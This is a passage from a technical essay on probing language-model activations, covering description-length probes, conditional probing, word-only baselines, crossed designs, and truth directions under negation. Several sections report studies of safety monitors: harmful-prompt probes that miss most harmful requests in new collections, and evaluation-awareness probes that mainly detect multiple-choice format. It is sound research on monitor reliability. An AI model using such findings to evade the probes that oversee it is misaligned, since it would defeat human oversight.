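Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, each with one of two labels, and encodes the labels in blocks of 100. The first block takes 100 bits at any layer. At layer A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 from the second block on, which takes 0.074 bits per text and brings the total to 167 bits. At layer B, the probe gives each label a probability of 0.5 until it has been trained on 500 texts and only then reaches 0.95, for a total of 537 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the labels are much harder to learn from layer B.

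Another version of the method charges directly for the probe's weights:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

α is the distribution over the weights that both people agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the number of bits needed to get from α to β, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The two versions gave similar results. For parts of speech in ELMo, Voita and Titov report these accuracies and code lengths (from the block version, in thousands of bits) for a probe with two hidden layers.

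| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the input embeddings, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative. Code length still distinguishes the two tasks, because the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones. Code length is also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, the probe scored 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second. Another seed reversed the order, with scores of 97.38% and 97.48%, but the code lengths for the two layers remained well separated.

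Measured by code length, the first layer is again better for parts of speech, contrary to the selectivity result. The results differ because the real tags are easiest to learn from the first layer, while words are hardest to memorise from the second.

A short code indicates that the probe learned a general rule rather than a memorised list, but the rule may still be about word meanings. Pleasant words already lie in similar directions in the input embeddings, so a probe may need only a few texts to learn that they go with happiness, which would also give a short code.

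### What a layer adds to the embeddings

A more direct approach is to give the probe the words and measure how much the layer improves its predictions. Researchers often just subtract the score of a probe on the input embeddings B from the score of a probe on the layer:

simple gain = Perf(layer) − Perf(B)

This can miss what the layer contributes, because the layer may have lost some of the information in B while adding something else. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give one probe both vectors, joined end to end, and compare it with a probe that gets the embeddings and a row of zeros:

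conditional gain = Perf([B; layer]) − Perf([B; 0])

Suppose we test a probe on 100 texts. In 60 of them, both the words and the situation show whether somebody is happy. In 20, only the words do, and in the other 20, only the situation does, as in the story about the university's letter. The embeddings carry the word clues, so a probe on them gets the first 80 texts right. On the last 20 it performs at chance and gets 10 right, for a total of 90.

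Suppose layer 2 carries the same word clues. Layer 30 has lost them for the 20 texts where only the words help, but it represents the situation in the 20 texts where only the situation helps. Layer 15 has the useful clues for 10 texts of each kind.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the layer alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Simple gain over embeddings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of layer and embeddings together | 90% | 95% | 100% |
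| Conditional gain | 0 | 5 points | 10 points |

Accuracy is the same at every layer even though the layers have replaced one kind of information with another, and only the conditional gain shows the change. In a real model, the residual stream often keeps much of the word signal, so accuracy would usually rise along with the conditional gain, though it may have little room to rise on an easy dataset.

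If Perf is measured in bits, the conditional gain estimates

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, layer)

where each H is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains after the best probe of a chosen type, such as a linear one, has made its prediction. Fixing the type of probe answers the objection that layers can't add information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to it in the mathematical sense, but it makes the content available to readers who can't break codes. In the same way, a layer can make a property available to a linear probe.

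Hewitt and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. The gains below are in bits and are derived from their full results. For sentiment, the probe's input is the average of the representations of all the words in a sentence from a film review.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, simple gain | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.175 |
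| Part of speech, conditional gain | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Sentiment, accuracy | 81.5% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 84.3% |
| Sentiment, conditional gain | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

For parts of speech, the simple gain falls by 20% between layers 4 and 12, while the conditional gain falls by only 3%, so most of the information lost is also available from the embeddings. For sentiment, the input embeddings alone are enough for 80.8% accuracy. The first layer reaches 81.5% but adds almost nothing to the embeddings, so sentiment is readable early in RoBERTa mainly because the words themselves indicate it. What the layers add beyond the embeddings peaks in the middle layers.

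If the probe reads the full stop at the end of a text, conditioning on the full stop's own embedding removes no information about the text's other words. The researcher should condition on the average embedding of the whole text instead. Otherwise, word information that attention only moved to the full stop will be mistaken for something the layer computed.

A positive gain can also come from words split into several tokens, because the first layers join the pieces. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) used a baseline that could help here, in which language models receive only the words of interest, without the rest of the sentence. A model can still join the pieces of "unhappiness" this way, so any gain the full sentence adds must come from context.

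### What untrained layers provide

Some of the gain over the embeddings doesn't require trained layers. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced everything above them with random matrices. The table compares code lengths, in thousands of bits, from the version that includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The last column gives the share of the total reduction that the untrained layer achieves.

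| Task | Embeddings | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer | Share without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 273 | 209 | 77% |
| Grammatical links | 158 | 103 | 80 | 71% |
| Who did what to whom | 411 | 306 | 228 | 57% |
| Which expressions corefer | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 41% |

A layer with random weights mixes the embeddings of neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn which neighbours go with which label. This is enough to produce most of the improvement in predicting parts of speech. If a probe does better on an early layer than on the embeddings, it may be only because it has access to more words.

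The code lengths for the two untrained layers were also almost identical on every task, while those for the trained layers differed. A flat profile can therefore arise in untrained layers.

What a comparison with a randomised model tests depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Li and colleagues reset the whole of GPT-2, including its embeddings, which also destroys word-level meaning. A trained model can beat that baseline just because it has good embeddings. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers, as Voita and Titov did, is a better test of whether the layers contribute anything beyond the words.

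### Words the probe has never seen

If a probe has only memorised which words go with which emotion, that won't help it with words that never occur in its training data. A researcher can therefore put all texts with "glad" or "furious" in the test set and train the probe on texts with other emotion words. If accuracy is 95% on familiar words and 70% on new ones, much of the probe's success depends on the words it was trained on. Comparing the two accuracies at every layer shows whether this dependence shrinks with depth.

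The standard control task is redundant when a probe is tested on word sequences it wasn't trained on. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* split its data this way in some of its tasks. The control probes could not predict random values for new sequences, and did worse than always predicting the average. Subtracting their negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score, but this increase is not evidence about the representation.

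Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, use this argument to reject control tasks for their study of letter counting. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the two p's in "apple", and tested them on words missing from the training data. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they studied. They argue that memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because the probes hadn't seen the test words before.

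Even if no exact word appears in both the training and test sets, related words can still leak information. "Apple" and "apples" count as different words, but they have similar embeddings and both contain two p's. A probe that has learned the answer for one may therefore get the other right without using any information about letters. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would prevent this, and the same applies to "happy", "happier" and "happiness".

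Testing a probe on words left out of training can't show that a property depends on context. The number of p's in "apple" is the same in every sentence, yet probes predict such counts for words left out of training. Similarly, a pleasantness probe trained without "glad" may still classify it correctly because the embedding of "glad" resembles that of "happy". If the probe already succeeds on new words at the input embeddings, word-level meaning is enough to explain the result.

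## Could the words alone tell the texts apart?

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise words, but not how much memorising them would help it predict the real labels. A word-only baseline measures this with a classifier that learns from the same texts and labels as the probe, but uses word counts instead of the model's internal representations.

To build one for happy and unhappy texts, the researcher counts the words in each text and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A standard weighting is TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency). In the version that Gangloff uses, the weight of a word in a text is

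(1 + log n) · (1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

where n is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts, and d is the number of texts that contain the word. If 39 of 400 texts contain "sorry" and all of them contain "the", a single "sorry" weighs 3.3 times as much as a single "the". Each text is now a list of weights. The researcher can compute a difference-in-means vector or train a linear classifier on these lists, just as she would on activations.

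If the baseline does as well as the probe, the dataset can't show whether the probe found a direction that tracks only words or one that tracks the reported situation, because either could have scored the same. The probe's success is then no evidence of anything beyond vocabulary, but it also doesn't show that the model tracks only words.

A probe that beats the baseline is better evidence only if the baseline is strong. Counts of single words miss the negation in "not happy", so many researchers also count pairs of adjacent words. A classifier trained on counts also has no information that "glad" resembles "happy", whereas a probe gets this from the model's embeddings. Gangloff partly closes this gap by compressing the weights to 512 dimensions, which places words that appear in the same texts close together.

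### How far the words get

Gangloff's texts come from a bank of 201 mathematical concepts, and the test of how well texts can be told apart used 136 of them. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. In all four models, the AUROC at the last token starts at chance, rises over the first quarter of the layers and then stays between 0.72 and 0.79 until the second-to-last layer.

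Word statistics reach 0.98 on the same texts, more than any layer of any of the four models. On paragraphs from Wikipedia, they reach 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle layers of R1-Qwen-7B. Attention could therefore produce this whole curve just by bringing part of the word information to the last token, so the curve need not mean that the network gradually identifies which concept a text is about.

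Scherbakov and colleagues ran a similar test on their 1,036 pairs of opposites, using 200 English stories for each side. Even though both stories of a pair share a situation, the median word-only AUROC was 0.986. In the stories about admitting or hiding an error, for example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. Removing 107 common function words lowered the median only to 0.984. The AUROC was lowest for pairs whose two sides use a similar vocabulary, such as egoism and altruism (0.719).

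The table also includes two other studies. *False Sense of Security* compared probes that detect harmful prompts with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, applied to counts of single words and short word sequences. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled passages of models' written reasoning with eight operations, such as recalling a formula or making a deduction.

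| Study | Task | Words alone | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangloff | 136 mathematical concepts (AUROC, last token) | 0.98 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | 1,036 pairs of opposites (median AUROC) | 0.986 | 0.985–0.997 |
| *False Sense of Security* | harmful or harmless prompt (accuracy) | mostly above 95% | above 98% |
| Jeong and colleagues | eight reasoning operations in Qwen3-8B (AUROC) | 0.849 | 0.937 |

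The two numbers in the second row come from slightly different tests, since the activations cover stories in five languages. The activations score clearly higher than the words alone only in the last row. In the other three tasks, high scores are almost no evidence of whether the model represents the property or the words that go with it.

### Comparing texts with similar word scores

Even when words separate the classes this well, a layer may distinguish texts that the words don't. To test this for each concept, Gangloff sorted all texts by their word-only score and divided them into 20 equal groups. Gangloff then computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, giving more weight to groups that allow more comparisons.

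| Representation | All texts | Texts with similar word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, plateau layers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Average over tokens, plateau layers | 0.95–0.97 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Word statistics | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The layers still do better than chance, so they may contain information that word statistics miss. But the texts are only loosely matched, as the last row shows. One concept's texts make up about 0.7% of the collection and each group holds 5%, so even the highest-scoring group contains several times as many texts about other concepts. Within that group, word scores still separate the texts with an AUROC of 0.86. These differences in wording could explain some or all of the layers' remaining success, and narrower groups would give a fairer test.

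The result also depends on how the researcher matches the texts. The averaged activations did better when Gangloff matched texts on their averaged input embeddings instead. Averaged embeddings are a weaker summary of a text's vocabulary, partly because they give "the" as much weight as "homomorphism", so a layer that does better than them may only be using the words more effectively.

Words can reveal a concept even when the text never names it. A proof by induction that never mentions induction still contains phrases like "base case". Gangloff also applied the vectors to two models' own reasoning on mathematical problems, to detect which technique a solution used. When the solution never named the technique, the vectors detected it with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 using words alone. After Gangloff removed the part of the scores that words could predict, the vectors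 performed at or below chance among problems from the same field.

### Knowledge that a concept vector misses

So far, these results would fit a model that represents little more than vocabulary. Gangloff tested this by looking at whether one concept includes another, which word counts are bad at capturing. For example, "every field is a ring" is true and "every ring is a field" is false, but the two sentences contain the same words. Concept vectors did no better than word counts on this test. Texts scored higher on closely related concepts than on distant ones, but the scores didn't show which of two concepts includes the other.

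Gangloff then had the models read 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", and trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones. The hardest cases are near misses. For example, the integers are an abelian group, meaning a group in which combining two elements in either order gives the same result, while S₃ is a group but not an abelian one. For each structure tested, the probe was trained only on statements about other structures. Its AUROC on members and near misses was about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B.

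The same probe trained on word counts reached only 0.20. A linear rule on single words is bound to do poorly here, because "not" makes the statement about the integers false and the one about S₃ true, but the rule must give "not" the same weight in both. Since the probe on activations succeeds, the models must represent the relation between object and structure, not just the words in the statement.

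The vector for "abelian group" measures what a text is about, not what is true in it. Texts about S₃ score higher than texts about the integers, probably because S₃ is the standard example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it discuss the property at length. Statements with and without "not" also get about the same score. Gangloff points out that this distinction is hard to see with emotions, since a text about anger is usually also angry.

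Gangloff also built difference-in-means vectors from questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?", subtracting the average activation at the object's name for non-members from the average for members. On objects not used to build them, these new vectors separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vectors. On longer texts about the objects, however, the new vectors got at most two of six near-miss comparisons right. A direction that matches a word-only baseline may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of texts and readout position more than the limits of the model.

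### Harmful words and harmful requests

Probes for harmful prompts show how such a direction can fail as a monitor. *False Sense of Security* trained each probe on everyday instructions and one of two collections of harmful questions. The probes were almost always right on new prompts from the same collections, but on two other collections of harmful requests they flagged at most 43% of the prompts, and one probe flagged none. A shift in all the scores could cause part of this drop. An AUROC on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have revealed such a shift, but the two new collections contain only harmful prompts.

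In another test, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their phrasing. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. Trigger words can't explain most of these errors, because GPT-4o had replaced them, so the probes must have relied largely on phrasing that the harmful collections share. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of two collections, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. This result doesn't show whether the probes would still flag harmful requests in new wording. Testing that requires a design that varies wording and meaning separately.

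The layer made little difference. These are the percentages for probes from three depths, with AdvBench as the new collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Prompts | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | same collections | 94.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 24.0 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same collections | 97.9 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 23.3 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
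| Qwen2.5-14B | same collections | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 32.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

On familiar collections, the probes score high and nearly the same across layers. Probes on later layers do somewhat better on AdvBench, so they may rely a little less on the wording of the training prompts. But a probe at any of these depths would still miss most of the harmful requests.

When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5 to 100% of them correctly. *False Sense of Security* concludes that models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use this understanding. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because the direct questions used the original prompts, in which harmful words and harmful requests still occur together. Asking the models about "How to make a bread" would have been a stronger test.

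### Does masking the telling words help?

A researcher can also remove the most revealing words and check how much the vector changes. Scherbakov and colleagues did this for ten of their pairs in Qwen3-8B. For each side of a pair, they found the 30 words whose frequency differed most from the other side and replaced them everywhere with random neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place". They then rebuilt the vector from the altered stories. At layer 21, the new vector had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original for eight of the ten pairs, and 0.91 and 0.78 for the other two. When they instead replaced 60 other words, chosen at random, the cosine was 0.98 or higher.

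This shows that most of the vectors don't depend on a few dozen words. The researchers also take it as a sign that the vectors capture the concept and not just its characteristic vocabulary. But stories about compassion contain far more than 30 words that suggest compassion, and the remaining ones may be enough to produce the same direction.

A vector made entirely of word embeddings could pass the test. Suppose it is the sum of 300 embeddings of equal length, and masking removes 60 of them. If the embeddings are all at right angles, the cosine between the vectors before and after masking is √(240/300), or 0.89. If each embedding instead has a cosine of 0.3 with a common direction, such as one for kindness, and the embeddings are otherwise unrelated, the cosine rises to 0.996, because the common part adds up across words while the rest mostly doesn't. The observed values of 0.94 to 0.98 lie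 between these two.

The word-only AUROC after masking is missing. If it is still 0.95, the altered stories are no better than the originals for ruling out a lexical explanation. A researcher could keep masking words until it falls to chance, then check whether the model's activations still separate the stories. But a story without any words that suggest compassion may no longer be about compassion.

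Pairs that words separate poorly are more useful. For self-preservation and selflessness, the word-only AUROC was 0.62 with function words removed. A high score for the model's vector on this pair would be much better evidence of an abstract concept than a stable cosine on a pair that words separate perfectly.

Vectors from separate sets of stories also agree more when the words on the two sides of a pair differ more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in all three models that Scherbakov and colleagues tested. Vocabulary predicted this agreement better than vectors built from input embeddings did. This would be expected if the vectors mostly reflected vocabulary, but opposites with similar vocabularies, like truthfulness and lying, may also be harder for the model to represent.

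### Marker words across the layers

Scherbakov and colleagues also tracked distinctive words, which they called marker words, through the layers of Qwen3-8B. They scored 3.3 million story tokens on the concept vectors and compared each score with how closely the token itself, or the tokens around it, resembled either side's marker words. The correlation for the current token fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation for preceding tokens levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22.

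In the middle layers, a token's score therefore depends more on what came before it than on the token itself. Content words give a clearer signal than punctuation marks in the input embeddings, but from layer 7 onwards punctuation marks give the clearer signal. The signal at a comma must come from context. But a running count of marker words would also correlate with the preceding words, so this change doesn't show that the model has moved from words to concepts.

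Another measurement seems to support reading the vectors as concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues nudged the input of a feed-forward layer along a chosen direction and measured how far its output moved along the same direction. A negative value means the layer partly cancels the nudge. At layer 10, the value was about −0.33 for the directions of marker words and −0.19 for concept vectors. The researchers cite the stronger suppression of marker words as evidence for this reading.

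However, random directions had a value of −0.34, almost the same as marker words. The layers cancelled nudges more strongly along directions in which the activations vary little, and concept vectors behaved like any other direction with similar variance. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore link the better survival of concept vectors to their higher variance. Single words may fade simply because each matters in only a few places. Activations would vary much more along a general direction for pleasant words, so it could survive as well as a direction for an abstract concept.

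### Inserting a few words

Researchers can also test a word's effect by adding it to text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for sparse autoencoder features that might seem to represent reasoning. In each setup, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. For each feature, they found the tokens where it was most active and inserted a few of them into web text, alone, as short phrases or with their usual context.

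Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the features became more active. This includes weak effects, where activity rose by only 0.2 standard deviations. In the three main models, 23 to 66% of the features showed a large effect, a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The share that became more active didn't change steadily with depth. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, it was 79% of the candidate features from one dataset at layer 17, 45% at layer 22 and 75% at layer 27.

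The way sparse autoencoders are trained may favour such features. Training usually penalises activity to keep the number of active units small. In the simplified case that Ma and colleagues analyse, the penalty reduces every component by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that to zero. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue like "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself varies from text to text and has the same total strength, but spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. Only about 5% of the reasoning's components exceed 0.2, and the reasoning keeps about 1% of its total squared strength.

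The injection test also has limits. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect, which makes a weak response more likely by chance. They measured the increase relative to unaltered web text, so a feature can count as responsive even if it remains far less active than in real reasoning. And a response to "wait" doesn't prove that a feature detects only that word, since the word is itself some evidence of reasoning.

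They used a harder test on 248 of the features that didn't respond, having another language model search for counterexamples. It wrote texts without reasoning that might activate the feature and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that might not. None of the 248 passed. This shows that no candidate was a pure reasoning feature, but it doesn't show that all of them were word detectors, because a determined search would probably find counterexamples for many useful classifiers too. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

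### A signal that survives four controls

Jeong and colleagues looked for such a distributed signal in whole activations instead of single features. They fitted a direction for each of their eight operations in three models, and the directions separated the operations best in the middle layers. GPT-5 labeled the data, and its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages, so the data inevitably contain some errors.

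Their word-only classifier is the most direct of four controls for vocabulary. Averaged activations beat it by 0.041 to 0.097 AUROC, depending on the model. In another control, they compared passages that shared an operation but few words with passages that shared many words but not the operation. The median score favoured the operation in all eight cases, though the difference was statistically clear in only five.

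The other controls tested whether surface features of the text could explain the results. In passages containing words typical of a competing operation, the AUROC was still 0.919 in Qwen3-8B and 0.884 in Qwen2.5-7B. It was 0.917 in passages where digits and mathematical symbols made up 50 to 75% of the tokens, although only five operations occurred often enough for this test. Together, the controls make it unlikely that the directions depend mainly on words typical of each operation.

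Some lexical explanations remain possible. The word-only classifier had to learn from at most a few hundred passages per operation, while the activations also carry what the model has learned about similar words. The activations can also reflect the text before the passage. For example, a deduction may often follow a recalled formula, so earlier words could help identify it. A baseline that averages the model's input embeddings over both the passage and the preceding text would cover both possibilities.

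The same caution applies to the peak in the middle layers. Jeong and colleagues measured it at a single token in the middle of each passage, so some of the rise must come from attention bringing in information about other words. They could recompute the lead at every layer with the broader baseline to see how much of the peak remains.

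## Does the direction follow the meaning when wording and meaning are varied separately?

In ordinary happy and unhappy texts, the wording and the emotion almost always go together. Matching texts on vocabulary or masking words reduces this correlation but rarely removes it. A researcher can remove it by writing texts in which the two vary independently.

### Four groups of texts instead of two

For the word "happy" and the property that somebody in the text is happy, she needs four groups:

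- Word and property: "She was happy about the letter."
- Word only: "She was not happy about the letter."
- Property only: the story in which a woman reads a letter twice and runs down to the kitchen to show her mother.
- Neither: the same woman reads the letter, puts it back in the envelope and goes upstairs.

At each layer, she finds a direction in the usual way and averages each group's scores along it. Suppose she gets these results, scaled so that the first group scores 1 and the last scores 0.

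| | Word and property | Word only | Property only | Neither | Word effect | Property effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The word effect is the average change in score when the word is added and the property stays the same. The property effect is the reverse:

word effect = ½ [(both − property only) + (word only − neither)]

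property effect = ½ [(both − word only) + (property only − neither)]

Adding the two formulas cancels everything except "both − neither", the contrast that ordinary datasets measure. An ordinary layer-wise profile therefore plots the sum of the two effects. Here the sum is 1.0 at both layers, so the direction seems to appear early and stay stable, although it mostly tracks the word at layer 3 and the property at layer 20.

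The four averages can also reveal an interaction, where the property matters more when the word is present. Suppose the average score is 1.0 for texts with both the word and the property, 0.3 for texts with only one of them, and 0.0 for texts with neither. Both effects are then 0.5, but the property adds 0.7 to the score when the word is present and only 0.3 when it is absent. The 0.3 is the relevant number for using the direction as a monitor, because a monitor has to work on texts that don't name the emotion.

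Crossing the two factors doesn't require more texts, because every text counts towards both effects. With the same total number of texts and equal spread in all groups, each effect has the same sampling error as the usual contrast. The hard part is writing the texts for each group. To expose a direction that only detects "not", the word-only group should also include texts without "not", like "She would have been happy with a letter". To test whether the direction tracks word-level meaning, the texts without the word must also avoid "glad", "delighted" and other pleasant words.

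If two labels agree on every training example, the training data can't determine which of them a probe has learned, and more ordinary text would not solve this problem. In natural text, for example, Scherbakov and colleagues found that their vector for admitting an error often responds near apologies and admissions, where word and property coincide. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game around this ambiguity. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and a rival the false value, so with an ally the true bit and the expected answer are the same.

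Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On rival trials, its AUROC at the last layer of a Gemma model was 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, although it had about twice as many examples. The model still represented the true bit, but the ally-trained probe had probably tracked the expected answer instead.

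### Detecting tests or detecting multiple choice?

Nguyen and colleagues' directions for telling tests from real use are meant to capture evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. But test questions also differ in format from users' messages. Devbunova (2026) varied the format and the purpose of the prompts separately in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

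The structured test prompts came from well-known benchmarks, and the free-form prompts from real use came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. For structured prompts from real use, a language model rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For free-form test prompts, Devbunova took the opening turns of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests. I computed the two effects from the reported percentages with the formulas above.

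| Training data | Structured, test | Structured, real use | Free-form, test | Free-form, real use | Format effect | Purpose effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tests against free-form real use | 98.8 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 2 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 7.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 96 |

The probe with the usual training data responds almost entirely to format at every depth. Between layers 8 and 31, it flagged 94.3 to 94.6% of the rewritten user messages as tests. It flagged almost none of the messages that the language model had rewritten in an academic tone without changing their structure, so formal language alone did not trigger it. But these percentages depend on a threshold, so the probe may still give real tests somewhat higher scores than rewritten messages.

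Format can shape a representation even when the answers look alike. Opiełka and colleagues changed their multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter. The vectors that had clustered by format still did.

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept, but this is less certain. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so it is unclear what a probe could use to classify it as one. The probe may have learned only to recognise the sources of the prompts, because it saw examples from all four during training.

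### Training on some wordings and testing on others

If each of the four groups occupies its own random place in a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can separate any two groups from the other two, even if the pairing means nothing. High accuracy on new examples from the same groups is therefore weak evidence of a general representation.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed a stricter test for recordings from monkeys' brains. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once without any signal. Which set of rules applied, called the context, was therefore not visible in any image. To test whether the brain represented it in an abstract format, Bernardi and colleagues measured cross-condition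 generalisation:

1. Choose some of the conditions from each context, such as the trials that end in a reward.
2. Train a linear decoder to tell the contexts apart in those conditions.
3. Test it on the conditions left out, such as the trials without a reward.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing the training conditions, and average the results.

Just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In a neighbouring region just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 0.9, but accuracy on conditions not used in training was about 0.8. Ordinary decoding alone would not have shown this difference.

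A small artificial network showed the same gap. Bernardi and colleagues trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a decoder could read every one of them from the network's last hidden layer with accuracy close to 1. But the decoder generalised to digits left out of its training only for the two splits the network had learned to report.

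For a decoder to generalise, the direction from one class to the other must be similar in every condition. With two wordings A and B, a researcher can check this directly:

parallelism = cos(m(happy, A) − m(unhappy, A), m(happy, B) − m(unhappy, B))

where m is the average activation of a group. Wordings that differ only in synonyms, such as "happy" and "glad", are too easy a test, so one of the two should be stories without emotion words.

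Zeng and Wang (2026) adapted the monkeys' task for Llama and Qwen models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. The models saw made-up words such as "baf" and "teq", answered "left" or "right", and received a reward for each correct answer. Now and then, the correct answers reversed for all words. A model that infers the reversal can switch all its answers after one mistake, without relearning each word.

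Zeng and Wang compared sessions where the models did this with sessions where they did not. In the higher layers, the context's cross-condition generalisation was 0.92 in the successful sessions and 0.81 in the others. The differences in the lower and middle layers were smaller or inconsistent. The made-up word the model had just read was clear from the lower layers onward, with a cross-condition generalisation of 0.99 in both kinds of session.

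That last number illustrates a limit of the test, since a direction that separates "baf" from "teq" generalises almost perfectly across contexts even though it tracks just which word is present. Passing the test shows only that a direction is invariant to whatever differs between the training and test conditions. The test can provide evidence against word identity only if the words differ between those conditions.

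### Truth, with and without "not"

Research on truth directions provides a real counterpart to the invented scores for layers 3 and 20. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones, using statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form, which by itself would suggest that the model represents truth in its early layers.

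On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. Probes began to work on negated statements only in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes capture surface features such as polarity, meaning whether the statement contains "not". But a direction that registered only the presence of "not" could not separate the training statements, because none of them contains it. The early direction more likely tracks whether the city and the country belong together. Let m be +1 if they do and −1 if they don't, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

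truth = m · n

An early score that depends only on m is correct for every affirmative statement and wrong for every negated one. A later score that depends on m · n is identical to the early score for affirmative statements and is also correct for negated ones.

The change is gradual. Poulis and colleagues measured the shares of truth-related variance along a direction that reverses under negation and along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses had a share of about 0.38 and the other about 0.1. Both shares were about 0.33 at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that holds under negation had the larger share. The probes' directions also turned sharply in the middle layers, so in this case comparing directions across layers would have given some warning of a change that didn't show in the accuracy curve.

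Other results are more favourable to a general truth direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

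They used a lenient criterion for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also tested each model at only one layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Success on four of six topics is about what one might expect at a layer halfway through the change. The larger models may represent truth more consistently, or the chosen layer may fall at a later stage of their processing. Repeating the test at every layer of every model would help distinguish these explanations.

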